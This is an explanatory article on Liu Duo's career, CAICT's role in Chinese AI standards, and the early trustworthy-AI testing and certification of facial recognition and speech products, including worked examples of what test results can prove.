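# Liu Duo, CAICT and the testing and certification of trustworthy AI in China

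## Who Liu Duo is, and how AI standards and certification work in China

Liu Duo is a Chinese telecommunications engineer and official. In 2016 she became president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research and testing institute in Beijing, and she later served as a vice mayor of Shanghai. CAICT helps write technical standards, which are published requirements or test methods, and tests products against them. In the years around her departure, it extended this work to artificial intelligence under the label "trustworthy AI" (可信AI), meaning AI that is reliable, explainable, accountable and fair, and that protects data. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which both promotes and regulates China's technology industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a separate agency, writes most of the country's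 binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.

### A career in telecommunications standards

Liu took her first degree in radio engineering at Tsinghua University and a master's degree at the acoustics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Liu Duo*, a biography published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. From 2011 to 2015 she was a vice president of the China Academy of Telecommunication Research, which became CAICT. As president of CAICT, she chaired an industry alliance for the industrial internet (the networking of factories and machines) and was vice chair of the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), which drafts standards for the telecommunications industry. She had also held posts in the ITU's standards arm, as vice chair of groups on next-generation networks and internet television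 and chair of an initiative on the internet of things.

The biography's list of her fields of study includes telecommunications networks, cloud computing, big data, industrial internet and network security, but not AI. The page is undated and probably comes from early in her presidency, so it is weak evidence about what she took up later. It does show what kind of standards work she knew. Telecommunications equipment from different makers has to work together, and a laboratory can determine whether it does. In China such equipment also needs official approval before it may connect to the public network, and CAICT offers the tests for that approval. The fairness and explainability of AI systems are harder to test this way because engineers have not agreed on how to measure them.

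The official notices on Liu's career don't say when she left CAICT. She had left by 26 May 2021, when her successor, Yu Xiaohui, spoke as the institute's president at a big-data exposition, as the news site 环球网 reported in *中国信通院余晓晖:工业互联网是数字化转型的路径和方法论* (2021). Anything CAICT published or launched from that day on came out under Yu, even if the work began under Liu. A programme from April 2021 could have come before or after the handover.

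The next dated record of her is a Shanghai city government notice of 5 July 2022, 上海市人民政府 (2022), which put her in charge of the city's tourism leading group and a resort district. By then or soon after, she had wider duties as vice mayor. An official résumé from the Shanghai Municipal Government lists her responsibilities as science and technology, the environment and the city's innovation centre, along with the directorship of the Zhangjiang high-tech park administration. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Vice Mayor:Liu Duo*, which seems to be a later page, adds data management, digital transformation and supervision of the city's Data Bureau. She therefore continued to work on technology policy, but as a city official with no formal role in CAICT's testing.

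On 26 September 2025 the standing committee of Shanghai's legislature voted to remove Liu as vice mayor, along with the heads of three municipal departments. GMT8 Press' *The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee voted on and passed relevant* (2025) gave no reason for her removal and mentioned no new post.

Yu had been chief engineer of CAICT's predecessor, according to ITU's *YU Xiaohui*. In September 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, moved him directly from head of CAICT, a testing institute, to vice minister of MIIT, the ministry that owns it. The state radio's website, 央广网, reported the appointment on 20 September in *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026).

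### What CAICT does

中国信通院's *新基建产品手册* (2020), a product manual issued in April 2020 during Liu's presidency, describes CAICT as a research institution directly under MIIT that supports the government on strategy, planning, policy, standards, testing and certification. 中国信通院's *产品服务导册* (2021), a service guide issued in July 2021, in the first months under Yu, gives a fuller account. It says CAICT had led the supporting work on drafts of 17 national-level policy documents and 112 ministerial ones since 2013. These totals are CAICT's own, cover all its fields, and do not show how much of any text it wrote. The guide also says CAICT supported the State Council's national AI development plan and MIIT's three-year AI action plan.

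The same guide also advertises services that CAICT sells. Its AI section lists services for companies and local governments, including technical trials, "trustworthy AI assessment testing", graded evaluations of AI systems, and advice on standards, policy and industrial planning. A separate section on security adds tests for products such as face and speech recognition. CAICT presents this breadth as its strength and calls itself the only institution in China that links every step from research through standards and testing to industrial promotion.

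The arrangement is practical because people who test products quickly learn which requirements are vague or impossible to measure, and can correct them in the next draft. CAICT also qualifies as a third-party assessor, since it neither makes nor buys the products it tests. But it is less detached than that term suggests, because it advises the companies whose products it tests and answers to a ministry with targets for the industry's growth.

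MIIT's position in AI policy explains why much of this work is technical and comparatively little is coercive. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy by the policy analyst Sheehan, describes the CAC as the lead author and enforcer of binding AI regulation. MIIT co-signs those rules and does much of the technical work behind them, largely through CAICT and industry standards bodies. Sheehan warns that outsiders can't see the rivalries inside this system clearly and that parts of the guide are informed speculation. The division of labour itself is fairly well established.

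### Kinds of standard, and who writes them

Chinese standards differ in who issues them and whether they are mandatory. The state standards authorities issue national standards. Ministries issue industry standards for their own sectors, and MIIT covers telecommunications and electronics. Associations and alliances issue association standards (团体标准), which their members agree on. Under the Standardization Law as revised in 2017, generally only national standards can be mandatory, and many of those are voluntary. Industry and association standards are voluntary, but they gain force if a regulation cites them or a buyer writes them into a contract.

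Association standards suit a young technology because members can publish them once they agree, without taking the text through a national committee, and can revise them when the technology changes. However, companies with a stake in a requirement have more say over it. MIIT was encouraging this route in Liu's last months at CAICT or just after. Its work plan for 2021, which the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2021) printed in March, called for at least 1,500 new or revised standards across the ministry's industries and 100 demonstration projects applying association standards. The plan covers far more than AI, and the number of standards does not measure whether products became safer.

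Four bodies matter most for AI standards, and CAICT's place differs in each.

| Body | What it works on | Who stands behind it | CAICT's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards, including AI security | CAC | Participant |
| TC28/SC42 | National standards for AI in general | The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), under MIIT | Participant |
| CCSA | Standards for the telecommunications industry | The telecommunications sector, under MIIT | Leading member; Liu was a vice chair |
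| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Alliance standards, white papers and industry cooperation | Four central state bodies | Organiser |

TC28/SC42 is the AI subcommittee of the national committee on information technology standards. It dates from March 2020 and covers national standards on AI's foundations, risk management, trustworthiness, governance and products, according to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). That is close to the area CAICT covers with its trustworthy AI label. But CESI, a separate institute under the same ministry, compiled the white paper, which lists CAICT as one of more than fifty contributing institutions, alongside Huawei, Baidu, Microsoft's Chinese company and several universities.

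CAICT is no more prominent in the subcommittee's working group on trustworthiness, which started in August 2020. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists a leader from the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three deputies from companies, including the face-recognition firm SenseTime. China therefore has at least two lines of standards work on "trustworthy AI" under one ministry, and a claim that a product meets a trustworthiness standard means little unless the reader knows whose standard it is.

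CAICT has the most room to act in AIIA. According to CAICT's July 2021 guide, the institute set up the alliance. The most detailed outside study, by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that a group of institutions led by the national planning commission, the science ministry, MIIT and the CAC established it in October 2017. Both accounts can be true if CAICT organised the alliance under the authority of the four state bodies.

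For *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, Luong and Arnold (2021) looked up every name on AIIA's membership list as of March 2020, during Liu's presidency. AIIA reported 630 members but listed only 567. Of these, 31 were academic institutions, 21 were government entities and 511 were companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and many start-ups. On paper, AIIA is an industry club, and it describes itself as market-driven and dominated by companies.

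Government members and state-owned enterprises were more heavily represented at the top of AIIA, making up nearly half of the vice-chairs, against 19 per cent of the board members and 9 per cent of the ordinary members. Luong and Arnold infer that AIIA's activities probably follow the central government's priorities when these differ from the industry's. The inference is reasonable, though it rests mainly on who holds the seats, and a state-owned telecommunications operator may well vote for its own commercial interest. Their other evidence also supports the inference. AIIA has argued that authoritative third-party platforms such as itself, rather than private companies, should lead the standardisation of AI chips. Its competitions also direct public money. The winner of a medical AI contest in 2018 received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20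 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

Joining such an alliance and taking part in its tests can bring a small company to the attention of officials, investors and large customers. This benefit is unrelated to safety, and it helps explain why firms might volunteer for assessments that no law requires.

### From a requirement to a certificate

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately misleading. Work on it illustrates how a general aim becomes a document that a company can show a customer. SESEC lists a standard on robustness requirements and evaluation methods for neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI, among the trustworthiness group's projects. The drafters first have to define what counts as a disturbance and how to measure the damage. They can draw on three kinds of method described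 in an international report that CESI summarises. Statistical methods measure performance over a set of test data, formal methods prove that a property holds for a whole range of inputs, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement.

The members then argue over the draft, outsiders comment on it, and the responsible body publishes it as a national, industry or association standard. The final wording determines what later tests can show. For example, the standard might require a face-recognition model to keep at least 95 per cent of its normal accuracy after the tester adds a fixed amount of visual noise to the photographs.

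To demonstrate compliance, a company submits one version of its product to a laboratory. The model correctly identifies 98 per cent of people in clean photographs and 94 per cent in the noisy ones. It has kept about 96 per cent of its accuracy, so it passes, and the laboratory writes a report recording the version, test data, method and result. The report covers only that version's performance on those pictures. It doesn't show whether the model would resist a printed pattern designed to fool the camera, unless the standard included that attack, and an update to the model the following month may make the result obsolete.

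An assessment can end there. The testing body may grade the result, publish a list of products that passed or issue a document with a seal, but its authority depends on its own reputation and the standard it used.

The State Council's Regulations on Certification and Accreditation define certification as a certification body's attestation that a product, service or management system conforms to technical regulations or standards. The body needs official approval. After issuing a certificate, it must keep checking what it certified, and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product stops conforming. A test report creates no such continuing duties, although a laboratory that issues results for the public to rely on needs its own official qualification.

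Certification can be voluntary or compulsory. The compulsory scheme, called CCC, covers listed categories of products, many of them electrical, that companies may not sell in China without the certificate and its mark. A mandatory standard does not always require a certificate, since the law can require companies to meet the standard and leave inspectors to catch those that don't.

In July 2021 CAICT's catalogue listed both kinds of service under the heading "testing and certification", but it classed CCC, information technology products, data centres and blockchain as certification (认证) and trustworthy AI as assessment testing (评估测试). A company that passed an assessment test could truthfully advertise a CAICT result, and a buyer could easily take it for certification in the legal sense. The word "certificate" (证书) on the document would not prove that it was. The buyer would need to know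 whether the issuer was acting as an approved certification body, under which certification rules, and for which version of the product.

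## Liu Duo's case for standards, and the AI standards written during her presidency

Searches under Liu's name have found no speech, signed article, interview or foreword about AI from her years as president of CAICT. She may well have produced some. Luong and Arnold cite a state-affiliated research centre's count of 40 AI conferences hosted by AIIA in 2019 alone, and as head of the institute that organised the alliance, she would have been an obvious speaker. Without such a text, it is unclear which AI risks she thought serious, or whether they included people losing control of advanced systems. CAICT published a good deal on AI while she ran it and more after she left, but those papers give the institute's view.

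Even the launch of AIIA left little record of Liu. Cheng (2017), in *China calls for AI alliance*, covered the ceremony on 13 October 2017 for the state newspaper China Daily. More than 240 companies and institutes had joined the alliance, and Cheng named CAICT among the institutes that would lead it. The official quoted was Lin Nianxiu, a deputy director of the national planning commission, who wanted companies and institutes to unite and improve the whole industry chain. Lin's quoted remarks don't mention risk.

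CAICT's material from those years has a similar emphasis. Wang Yuntao, who worked for both CAICT and AIIA, gave an undated presentation, *What we do to embrace the Intelligence new norm*, that seems to come from Liu's presidency. It began with the growth of China's AI industry and the benefits of AI to people across the country. CAICT's product manual of April 2020 lists AI as one of seven kinds of "new infrastructure", alongside 5G networks and charging points for electric cars. The institute hoped to help build infrastructure that was efficient, affordable, green, and safe and reliable.

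### The argument for standards

CAICT's case for governing AI risk through standards and outside testing is scattered across papers and presentations, several of them from after Liu's departure. The combined argument is that AI does harm through particular products, and that principles such as fairness are too general to check a product against. Standards therefore have to turn those principles into requirements that a laboratory can measure. An outside test then shows buyers and regulators which products comply, and all of this can happen faster than a legislature can pass a law. Nothing found so far ties any of these steps to Liu personally.

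The clearest statement that the risks lie in products is in Wang (2023), *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, which dates from March 2023, when Yu Xiaohui was president. It lists incidents that had damaged trust in AI. Researchers had reportedly used specially made glasses to fool the face recognition on 19 phones. Fake video was making it harder to tell true from false, and question-and-answer models had revealed personal information. Wang also used the phrase "loss of control" to refer to cars, citing press statistics that it was behind more than 90 per cent of Tesla accidents. That figure is weak evidence about driver-assistance software, since a driver can lose control of any car. But each of Wang's examples involves a product or service that a tester could examine.

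CAICT had started from a broader public worry about AI in its 2018 *AI Security White Paper*, published during Liu's presidency. The white paper linked this worry to AI's ability to simulate human intelligence and substitute for the human brain, according to DigiChina's 2019 translation of excerpts. It traced the worry from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. The passage reports these fears without endorsing them.

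Of CAICT's publications, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance, comes closest to the argument that general principles are weak. In it, CAICT wrote that carrying risk governance into technical innovation, product development and deployment was the inevitable choice for answering public concern and preventing safety risks. CAICT and a research arm of the online retailer JD had earlier tried to turn principles into practice in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but it too came out under Yu.

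CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书（2019 年）* (2019), a white paper on AI and data security from Liu's presidency, supports the claim that standards should supply the detail. It makes seven recommendations, in an order that may mean little: balancing development and security, ethical norms, new laws, better supervision, a sounder system of standards, technical tools, and the training of specialists. CAICT was therefore asking for standards alongside legislation rather than in place of it.

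CAICT has made the case for outside assessment more through its work than through explicit argument. It sells assessments, so it gains if others accept that case. In July 2025, when AIIA's members already had a set of voluntary safety commitments, CAICT said it would use disclosure and "testing and verification" to put them into practice, according to a notice on the security news site 安全内参 (2025). The reasoning is sound within limits, because a customer who can't inspect a face-recognition model learns something from a competent outsider's test if the test covers the way the customer will use the model.

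The most direct statement about speed comes from the ITU, where Liu once held standards posts. Lamanauskas, its deputy secretary-general, argues in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* that legal frameworks change slowly while technical standards can keep up with private innovation. Lamanauskas counts 120 published ITU standards on AI and another 130 in development, but these totals don't show how quickly the ITU produces standards.

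An international standard can take longer to produce than a national law because countries have to agree on it. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. More than three years later, in November 2026, China was still working with other countries on an international guide to generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. 央视新闻 (2026), in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, called it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing the technology.

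### The limits of measurement

The argument is weakest where a principle becomes a requirement, because drafters can only require what someone knows how to measure. All 19 phones might have passed a test on noisy photographs, and the glasses would still have unlocked them. Drafters can add the trick to the standard once engineers understand it, and later phones will resist it, but by then attackers have already had time to use it. That delay may be tolerable when the result is some unlocked phones, but it is a poor arrangement for a failure that must not happen even once.

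Fairness presents a different difficulty, since engineers can measure it in several ways that conflict. Suppose a bank's model screens 100 loan applicants from each of two towns. In one town 50 of them would repay a loan, and in the other 20 would. The model identifies all of them correctly, so it approves 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. It would fail a standard that requires equal approval rates but pass one that requires equal error rates, because it made no errors. A laboratory can calculate both figures, but the drafting committee has to decide which kind of equality the bank owes its applicants, and a company reading the finished standard may never notice that the committee made this choice.

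Loss of control is even harder to test. A tester can check that a system has a stop button, keeps a log and lets an operator take over within two seconds, but these checks don't measure whether a very capable system would act to prevent people from stopping it. No agreed test for that existed during Liu's presidency.

*Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reports that Chinese industry experts and academics pledged to uphold security in AI, including privacy protection, fair algorithms and the peaceful use of technology. They did so in September 2018, after the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development came out alongside the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. There is no evidence on whether Liu or CAICT took part. AIIA published its own safety commitments in December 2024, and CAICT and its partners added "frontier" risks, those of the most advanced models, in the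 expanded version of July 2025, according to the 安全内参 notice.

Liu has no known reply to the measurement objection, but CAICT's later papers could support two. The first is that tests can improve along with the technology. CAICT's January 2026 report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告*, describes a system of benchmark tests that is continually upgraded. This works for the phones and the glasses, but it helps less with a failure that has not happened yet, because the testers don't know what to add.

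The other reply is that a standard can regulate a company's procedures when nobody can measure the outcome. CAICT's 2024 report on risk governance proposed a framework for companies that starts with governance of the whole system, then covers identifying, assessing and responding to risks. An auditor can check whether a company looked for risks, recorded what it found and made someone responsible for acting on it. This is valuable because many accidents begin with a risk that somebody noticed but nobody was responsible for addressing. But a company that passes has only shown that it followed the procedure, and its product may still be unsafe in a way its staff did not think of.

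CAICT has conceded part of the objection. *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), its report on AI safety governance, also from January 2026, says that AI safety is harder to test and assess than ordinary network and data security, that defences are still exploratory, and that traditional management methods fit poorly. The two January reports are compatible, since tests can improve every year while the systems they cover change faster.

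### Pledges, white papers and a national plan

AIIA's main statement of principle from Liu's presidency was a "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry. The alliance released a draft on 31 May 2019 and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. According to DigiChina's translation (2019), the aims included a "correct view" of AI development, basic principles and operational guides for developing and using AI, and a fair and orderly environment for the industry. The American think tank New America (2019), which also published the text in English, saw the pledge as a possible common starting point for Chinese efforts but found its contents "relatively general".

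New America highlighted the draft's phrase "secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控). Chinese officials had for years applied the phrase to computer equipment, often meaning equipment that did not leave China dependent on foreign suppliers, so its use in the draft was not necessarily an early commitment to keeping AI under human control. Endorsing the phrase in both senses did not require a company to change its products, and laboratories could not test for either sense until someone defined it.

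CAICT organised AIIA, so it probably contributed heavily to the pledge. AIIA was also equipped to draft such texts. Luong and Arnold count ten working groups, including one on standardisation and another on policy and regulation, which gathered views from public and private partners and published white papers. This evidence does not show who wrote the pledge, and the date of any final version is uncertain. AIIA also produced guidelines on trustworthy AI, but it is uncertain whether they date from Liu's presidency.

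A few months later, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee backed by the CAC, surveyed the field in a white paper dated October 2019. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later had it translated. According to CSET's edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), the appendices list all of China's AI security standards at that date and give examples of security techniques from Chinese technology companies and IBM. A list like this helps drafters find gaps and avoid writing the same requirement twice. The company examples are also useful, because a committee without its own test methods has to take them from whoever has built some. CESI, the other MIIT institute working on AI standards, posted the paper on its website on 1 November, and the translators used that copy. CAICT took part in TC260, but its contribution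 to this paper is unknown.

CAICT probably had more influence in CCSA, the telecommunications standards association, where it was a leading member and Liu was a vice chair. But it is unclear which AI standards CCSA completed in those years. The nearest evidence is a talk that Zhang Xueli, from CAICT's institute for cloud computing and big data, gave at an internet-of-things conference in Aarhus, Denmark, in June 2019. *Standardization on AI and Big in China* (Zhang, 2019) treated AI and big data standards together, so CAICT's early AI standards may have grown out of its work on data platforms. By December 2024, CAICT had a separate AI institute, which issued the report on risk governance.

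On 27 July 2020 the Standardization Administration of China (2020) issued the most ambitious document of the period, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System*, jointly with the CAC, the national planning commission, the science ministry and MIIT. The five departments wanted to settle the overall design by 2021 and do preliminary research on more than 20 key standards, covering general technologies, particular fields such as speech and vision, and ethics. They wanted an initial system of standards by 2023, with priority for data, algorithms, systems and services. Ten sectors would go first, including manufacturing, finance, health care and the courts. The plan also called for a platform to test and verify the standards themselves.

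The 2021 target was modest because officials could meet it without publishing any standards. CAICT's contribution is again hard to establish, because the Chinese text, which 环球网 reprinted from MIIT's science and technology department, does not mention the institute. CAICT may have helped its ministry prepare the plan, as it did with other policies, but that is a guess.

MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) replaced the 2020 plan, this time with MIIT first among the issuing departments. The number of standards did grow. Officials said at a government press conference on 26 August 2026 that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, 新京报 (2026) reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*. It is unclear how many of these came from the 2020 plan or how many companies apply them.

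To a large extent, the 2020 plan is detailed where engineers already had something to measure and thin elsewhere, which is consistent with the measurement objection. It divides standards into eight groups, from terminology and chips to industrial applications. One group, security and ethics, is meant to apply across all the others. Its security part has six subdivisions, including the trustworthiness of algorithms, the safety of supply chains, and indicators for testing models and applications. Ethics gets one sentence, which calls for standards on the demands that arise when AI services conflict with traditional morality and the legal order, with medicine, transport and emergency rescue as the priorities. The descriptions of the security standards don't mention people losing control of an AI system.

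The exceptions include the standards the departments planned for quantum AI systems that would exchange information with their surroundings in real time. Nobody had such a system to test in 2020, but planning a standard does not commit anyone to a method of measurement.

Even a well-developed standard does not settle whether a use of AI is acceptable. In its 2021 white paper, CESI described applications that included mass surveillance as well as smart logistics. A camera network can do well on every technical test, recognising faces accurately, resisting tampering and protecting its stored data, while the people it watches still have good reason to object to it.

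The 2020 plan was most practical about products already on sale. The departments suggested starting security standards with applications that were mature, widely used or in urgent need of protection, such as smart door locks, smart speakers, automated risk control and automated customer service. Their plans for speech covered recognition, synthesis, equipment and interfaces, and those for biometrics covered faces, fingerprints, irises and voices. Companies in these fields had products to submit, and laboratories knew roughly how to test them.

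## The first tests and certificates for facial recognition and speech products

Facial recognition already had a respected outside test before CAICT offered one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public comparison of algorithms, and in November 2018 Chinese developers held the top five places. TechNode (2018) reported that the start-up Yitu came first with an accuracy above 99 per cent, and SenseTime came third and fourth. Since NIST had already shown that a laboratory could measure how accurately a product recognises faces, CAICT had more to add on data protection and fairness, which an accuracy ranking does not cover.

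### From alliance tests to the first certificates

AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT organised, appears to have tested commercial AI systems in 2020, but the exact date, the companies and the number of products are not known. Almost any test from that year would fall within Liu's presidency. State radio still quoted her as president on 15 December, evidently in 2020, about the following year's plans for 5G networks (Lü, *我国累计建成5G基站71.8万个 明年建设计划还在制定中*).

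In April 2021 CAICT opened a programme called "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" and invited Chinese AI companies to submit products. MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), an article by Sheehan, describes it as CAICT's first official programme of this kind, so less formal tests may have come earlier. Either Liu or Yu could have been in charge at the launch. Test methods take months to write, so some of the preparation probably happened under Liu, but no known document shows what she decided.

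CAICT issued its first certificates under Yu. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) reports that the first batch, for facial recognition systems, was issued in November 2021. He says CAICT was working with AIIA to "test and certify" AI systems, but doesn't name the companies or say whether these were certificates in the legal sense.

CAICT also set up a group for the facial recognition industry, the Trusted Face Application Protection Plan. The group writes standards based on existing law, tests products, shares information about safety problems and promotes self-regulation, according to Biometric Update's *Telpo joins Chinese facial recognition best practices group*. The group claimed 100 members by 20 January 2022. One member, Telpo, which sells a terminal that checks a person's temperature and identity, acknowledged that large-scale facial recognition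 had led to abuse, discrimination and leaks of private information.

Telpo had also obtained an official laboratory accreditation in January 2021. It covers the company's ability to produce accurate measurements, while membership of the plan means only that the company joined a group with certain aims. Neither proves that a particular terminal passed an outside test, though a customer could easily think so.

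In March 2022 CAICT added a data compliance assessment for mobile apps that use facial recognition, for example to log users in. Trivium China's *Watching the face watchers* (2022) reports that developers of software kits, the ready-made components that other companies build into their apps, could also apply. Including them was sensible because a fault in one kit can affect every app that contains it.

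| Date | Step | President of CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (exact date uncertain) | AIIA tests commercial AI systems | Liu, at least until 15 December |
| April 2021 | CAICT opens "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" | Liu or Yu |
| July 2021 | CAICT and JD publish their white paper | Yu |
| November 2021 | CAICT issues the first facial recognition certificates | Yu |
| By January 2022 | The face protection plan claims 100 members | Yu |
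| March 2022 | CAICT opens the data assessment for apps | Yu |

### The white paper behind the scheme

CAICT explained what it meant by trustworthy AI most fully in a July 2021 white paper with JD's research arm, JD Explore Academy. The paper gives trustworthy AI five characteristics: it is reliable and controllable, it is transparent and explainable, it protects data, it makes clear who is responsible, and it is diverse and inclusive. MacroPolo found that these match a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and fit closely with the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The white paper reviews European regulation, White House orders and projects at IBM, and its preface quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 call for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable.

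The white paper treats testing as a main way to achieve the five characteristics. Sheehan found this one of its most promising ideas, because shared tests had already driven progress elsewhere in AI. In the ImageNet contest, for example, researchers compared how well their models recognised objects in a common set of labelled photographs. ImageNet is a better precedent for testing robustness than for testing explainability. People can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, but they have no agreed standard for whether an explanation is good. Sheehan expected the first evaluations to be crude for reasons like this.

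By March 2023 CAICT had a list of six tests and reviews. Wang's presentation that month, made under Yu, showed them alongside the five characteristics. They correspond roughly as follows.

| Characteristic | What the developer should build in | Test or review |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | A way for a person to take over; protection against attacks on the model | Security and robustness |
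| Transparent and explainable | Explanations of the system's purpose and functions | Reproducibility |
| Data protection | Rules for handling data; techniques that hide individuals in it | Compliance of data collection, use and storage |
| Clear responsibility | Better logs; a means of compensating users | Traceability |
| Diverse and inclusive | Broad samples of data; channels for complaints | Fairness |

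Some of these tests measure the intended quality better than others. A traceability test can show whether an investigator could tell from the logs who changed a system and when, which is most of what clear responsibility requires. Reproducibility is a poor measure of transparency, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time without anyone understanding why.

The review of data handling covers a harm that accuracy tests would not reveal. Wang described facial recognition apps that photographed users' whole bodies without telling them, and experts advised people to get dressed before using them. Wang used this example to argue that "empty talk" of trustworthy AI was not enough, and also cited scholars who accused companies of publishing ethical principles as "moral whitewashing".

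Besides testing, the CAICT and JD white paper recommended more use of federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise so that outsiders can't work out any one person's record. The translators' summary presents both as defences against cyberattacks, but they mainly protect privacy, and a face-login product that used both could still accept a photograph in place of its owner's face.

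The paper called for commercial AI insurance and more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI. Insurance could support testing if insurers charged less for products with good results. But to set the price, insurers would need to know how often tested products fail in use and what the failures cost, and a pass or a seal doesn't provide either figure.

The 2021 document deals largely with products and companies, but it also advises caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. None of the six tests on Wang's later list directly addresses the danger of such AI.

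### What a test result can prove

The security tests for face and speech products in CAICT's July 2021 service guide also covered deepfakes, and CAICT said it could monitor products and security incidents. It was still building a platform for testing AI data security and another for monitoring AI products in use. The guide lists services but gives no methods or thresholds.

It is unclear which standard and pass mark applied to the facial recognition certificates of November 2021, or how many and which products passed, though CAICT may have published these details in Chinese. It is also unclear whether every product was tested for accuracy, resistance to attack, data protection and fairness, or whether companies could choose among these tests. Wang's 2023 list shows what the wider scheme covered by then, but it may not apply to the first batch.

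These details matter because a pass can mean very different things. In an invented example, a laboratory tests a product that lets people log in with their faces. Other people try to log in to the owner's account 10,000 times, without any disguise, and the product wrongly accepts them 10 times, a false acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent, because 10 errors are too few for a precise estimate.

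Whether a false acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on the use. A phone compares each face only with its owner's. If the police use the same software to compare a stranger with a watch list of 10,000 people, they should expect about 10 false matches from a single search. The developer can reduce false acceptances by making the software stricter, but it will then reject more of the people it should recognise, so a useful pass mark has to limit both kinds of error.

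Suppose the laboratory then attacks the login product 300 times with printed photographs, and every attempt fails. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attack works with probability *p*, the probability that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The laboratory can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once, so it also matters whether the product locks after a few failures.

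The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. The laboratory would learn much less from three hundred attempts with the same photograph than from attempts with many photographs of many people. Even a well-designed trial with photographs doesn't test the software against masks, or against forged video that an attacker feeds straight into it in place of the camera's picture. Zhang Wu (2024), in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, dealt with forged video of this kind, made with real-time deepfakes. A customer with an older certificate would need to know whether the testers had tried this attack.

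Speech products need different measurements. Testers can check a product that turns speech into text by counting its errors against a correct transcript. If a speaker reads 100 Chinese characters and the software gets three wrong, leaves one out and adds one, its error rate is 5 per cent. But an average can hide unfairness. If nine speakers in ten use standard Mandarin and get an error rate of 3 per cent, while the tenth has a strong regional accent and gets 15 per cent, the overall rate is 4.2 per cent, which looks respectable. For a product that identifies people by voice, the laboratory would also need to try to fool it with recordings and cloned voices.

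The public record contains even less about CAICT's early speech assessments. It does not include the standard, the pass mark, the results, the number of products that passed or the date of any first certificate. The drafters had material to work with, because the Standardization Administration of China's 2020 plan was particularly detailed on speech and language. But that plan was for national standards and does not show which requirements CAICT applied.

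The FIDO Alliance's product register shows how much a certifier can disclose. In May 2024 the alliance, an international industry group that sets login standards, started certifying software that checks a person's face against an identity document. The tests cover accuracy, bias and "liveness", meaning whether a real person is in front of the camera, according to FIDO Alliance (2024). An entry in *FIDO Certified Products* for software from iProov lists the version, the requirements, the laboratory and the certificate's expiry date, along with a false acceptance rate of 0.021 per cent, a false rejection rate of 0.14 per cent and an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. To judge the last figure, a buyer would also need to know how many attacks were tried. FIDO's programme began more than two years after CAICT issued its first certificates, so it is a better guide to what CAICT could publish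 now than to what was normal in 2021.

### Three routes to governing AI

CAICT's testing was one of three approaches that Sheehan saw emerging in China in the second half of 2021. The CAC was writing binding rules. In August it released thirty draft rules on the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, video apps and search results, including a duty to explain and remedy violations of users' rights. It then released a three-year plan for governing all internet algorithms. The science ministry relied mainly on ethical principles, and in July it asked universities, laboratories and companies to set up their own ethics committees. CAICT was developing tools to measure whether a system worked as it should.

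Sheehan judged the CAC's approach the most mature and the science ministry's the lightest. CAICT's was still at an early stage, and MIIT's leaders had not yet issued their own policy document on trustworthy AI. Sheehan treated that as a sign to watch, since a testing institute cannot require companies to obtain its certificates.

The three approaches could also support one another. The CAC might order a company to explain its recommendation algorithm, and Sheehan expected CAICT to provide the way for inspectors to judge the explanation. A company's ethics committee might be the first to notice a problem that neither the rule nor the test covered. Sheehan also thought MIIT might gain influence as regulation spread to cars and medicine, where the CAC had less experience.

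Testing could not settle where facial recognition is acceptable. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security later addressed that question in their *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, in force since 1 June 2025. The measures require that people have another way to prove who they are when they log in to apps and websites, and that anyone processing facial data have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity. They exempt research and the training of algorithms, which together are a large use of people's faces.

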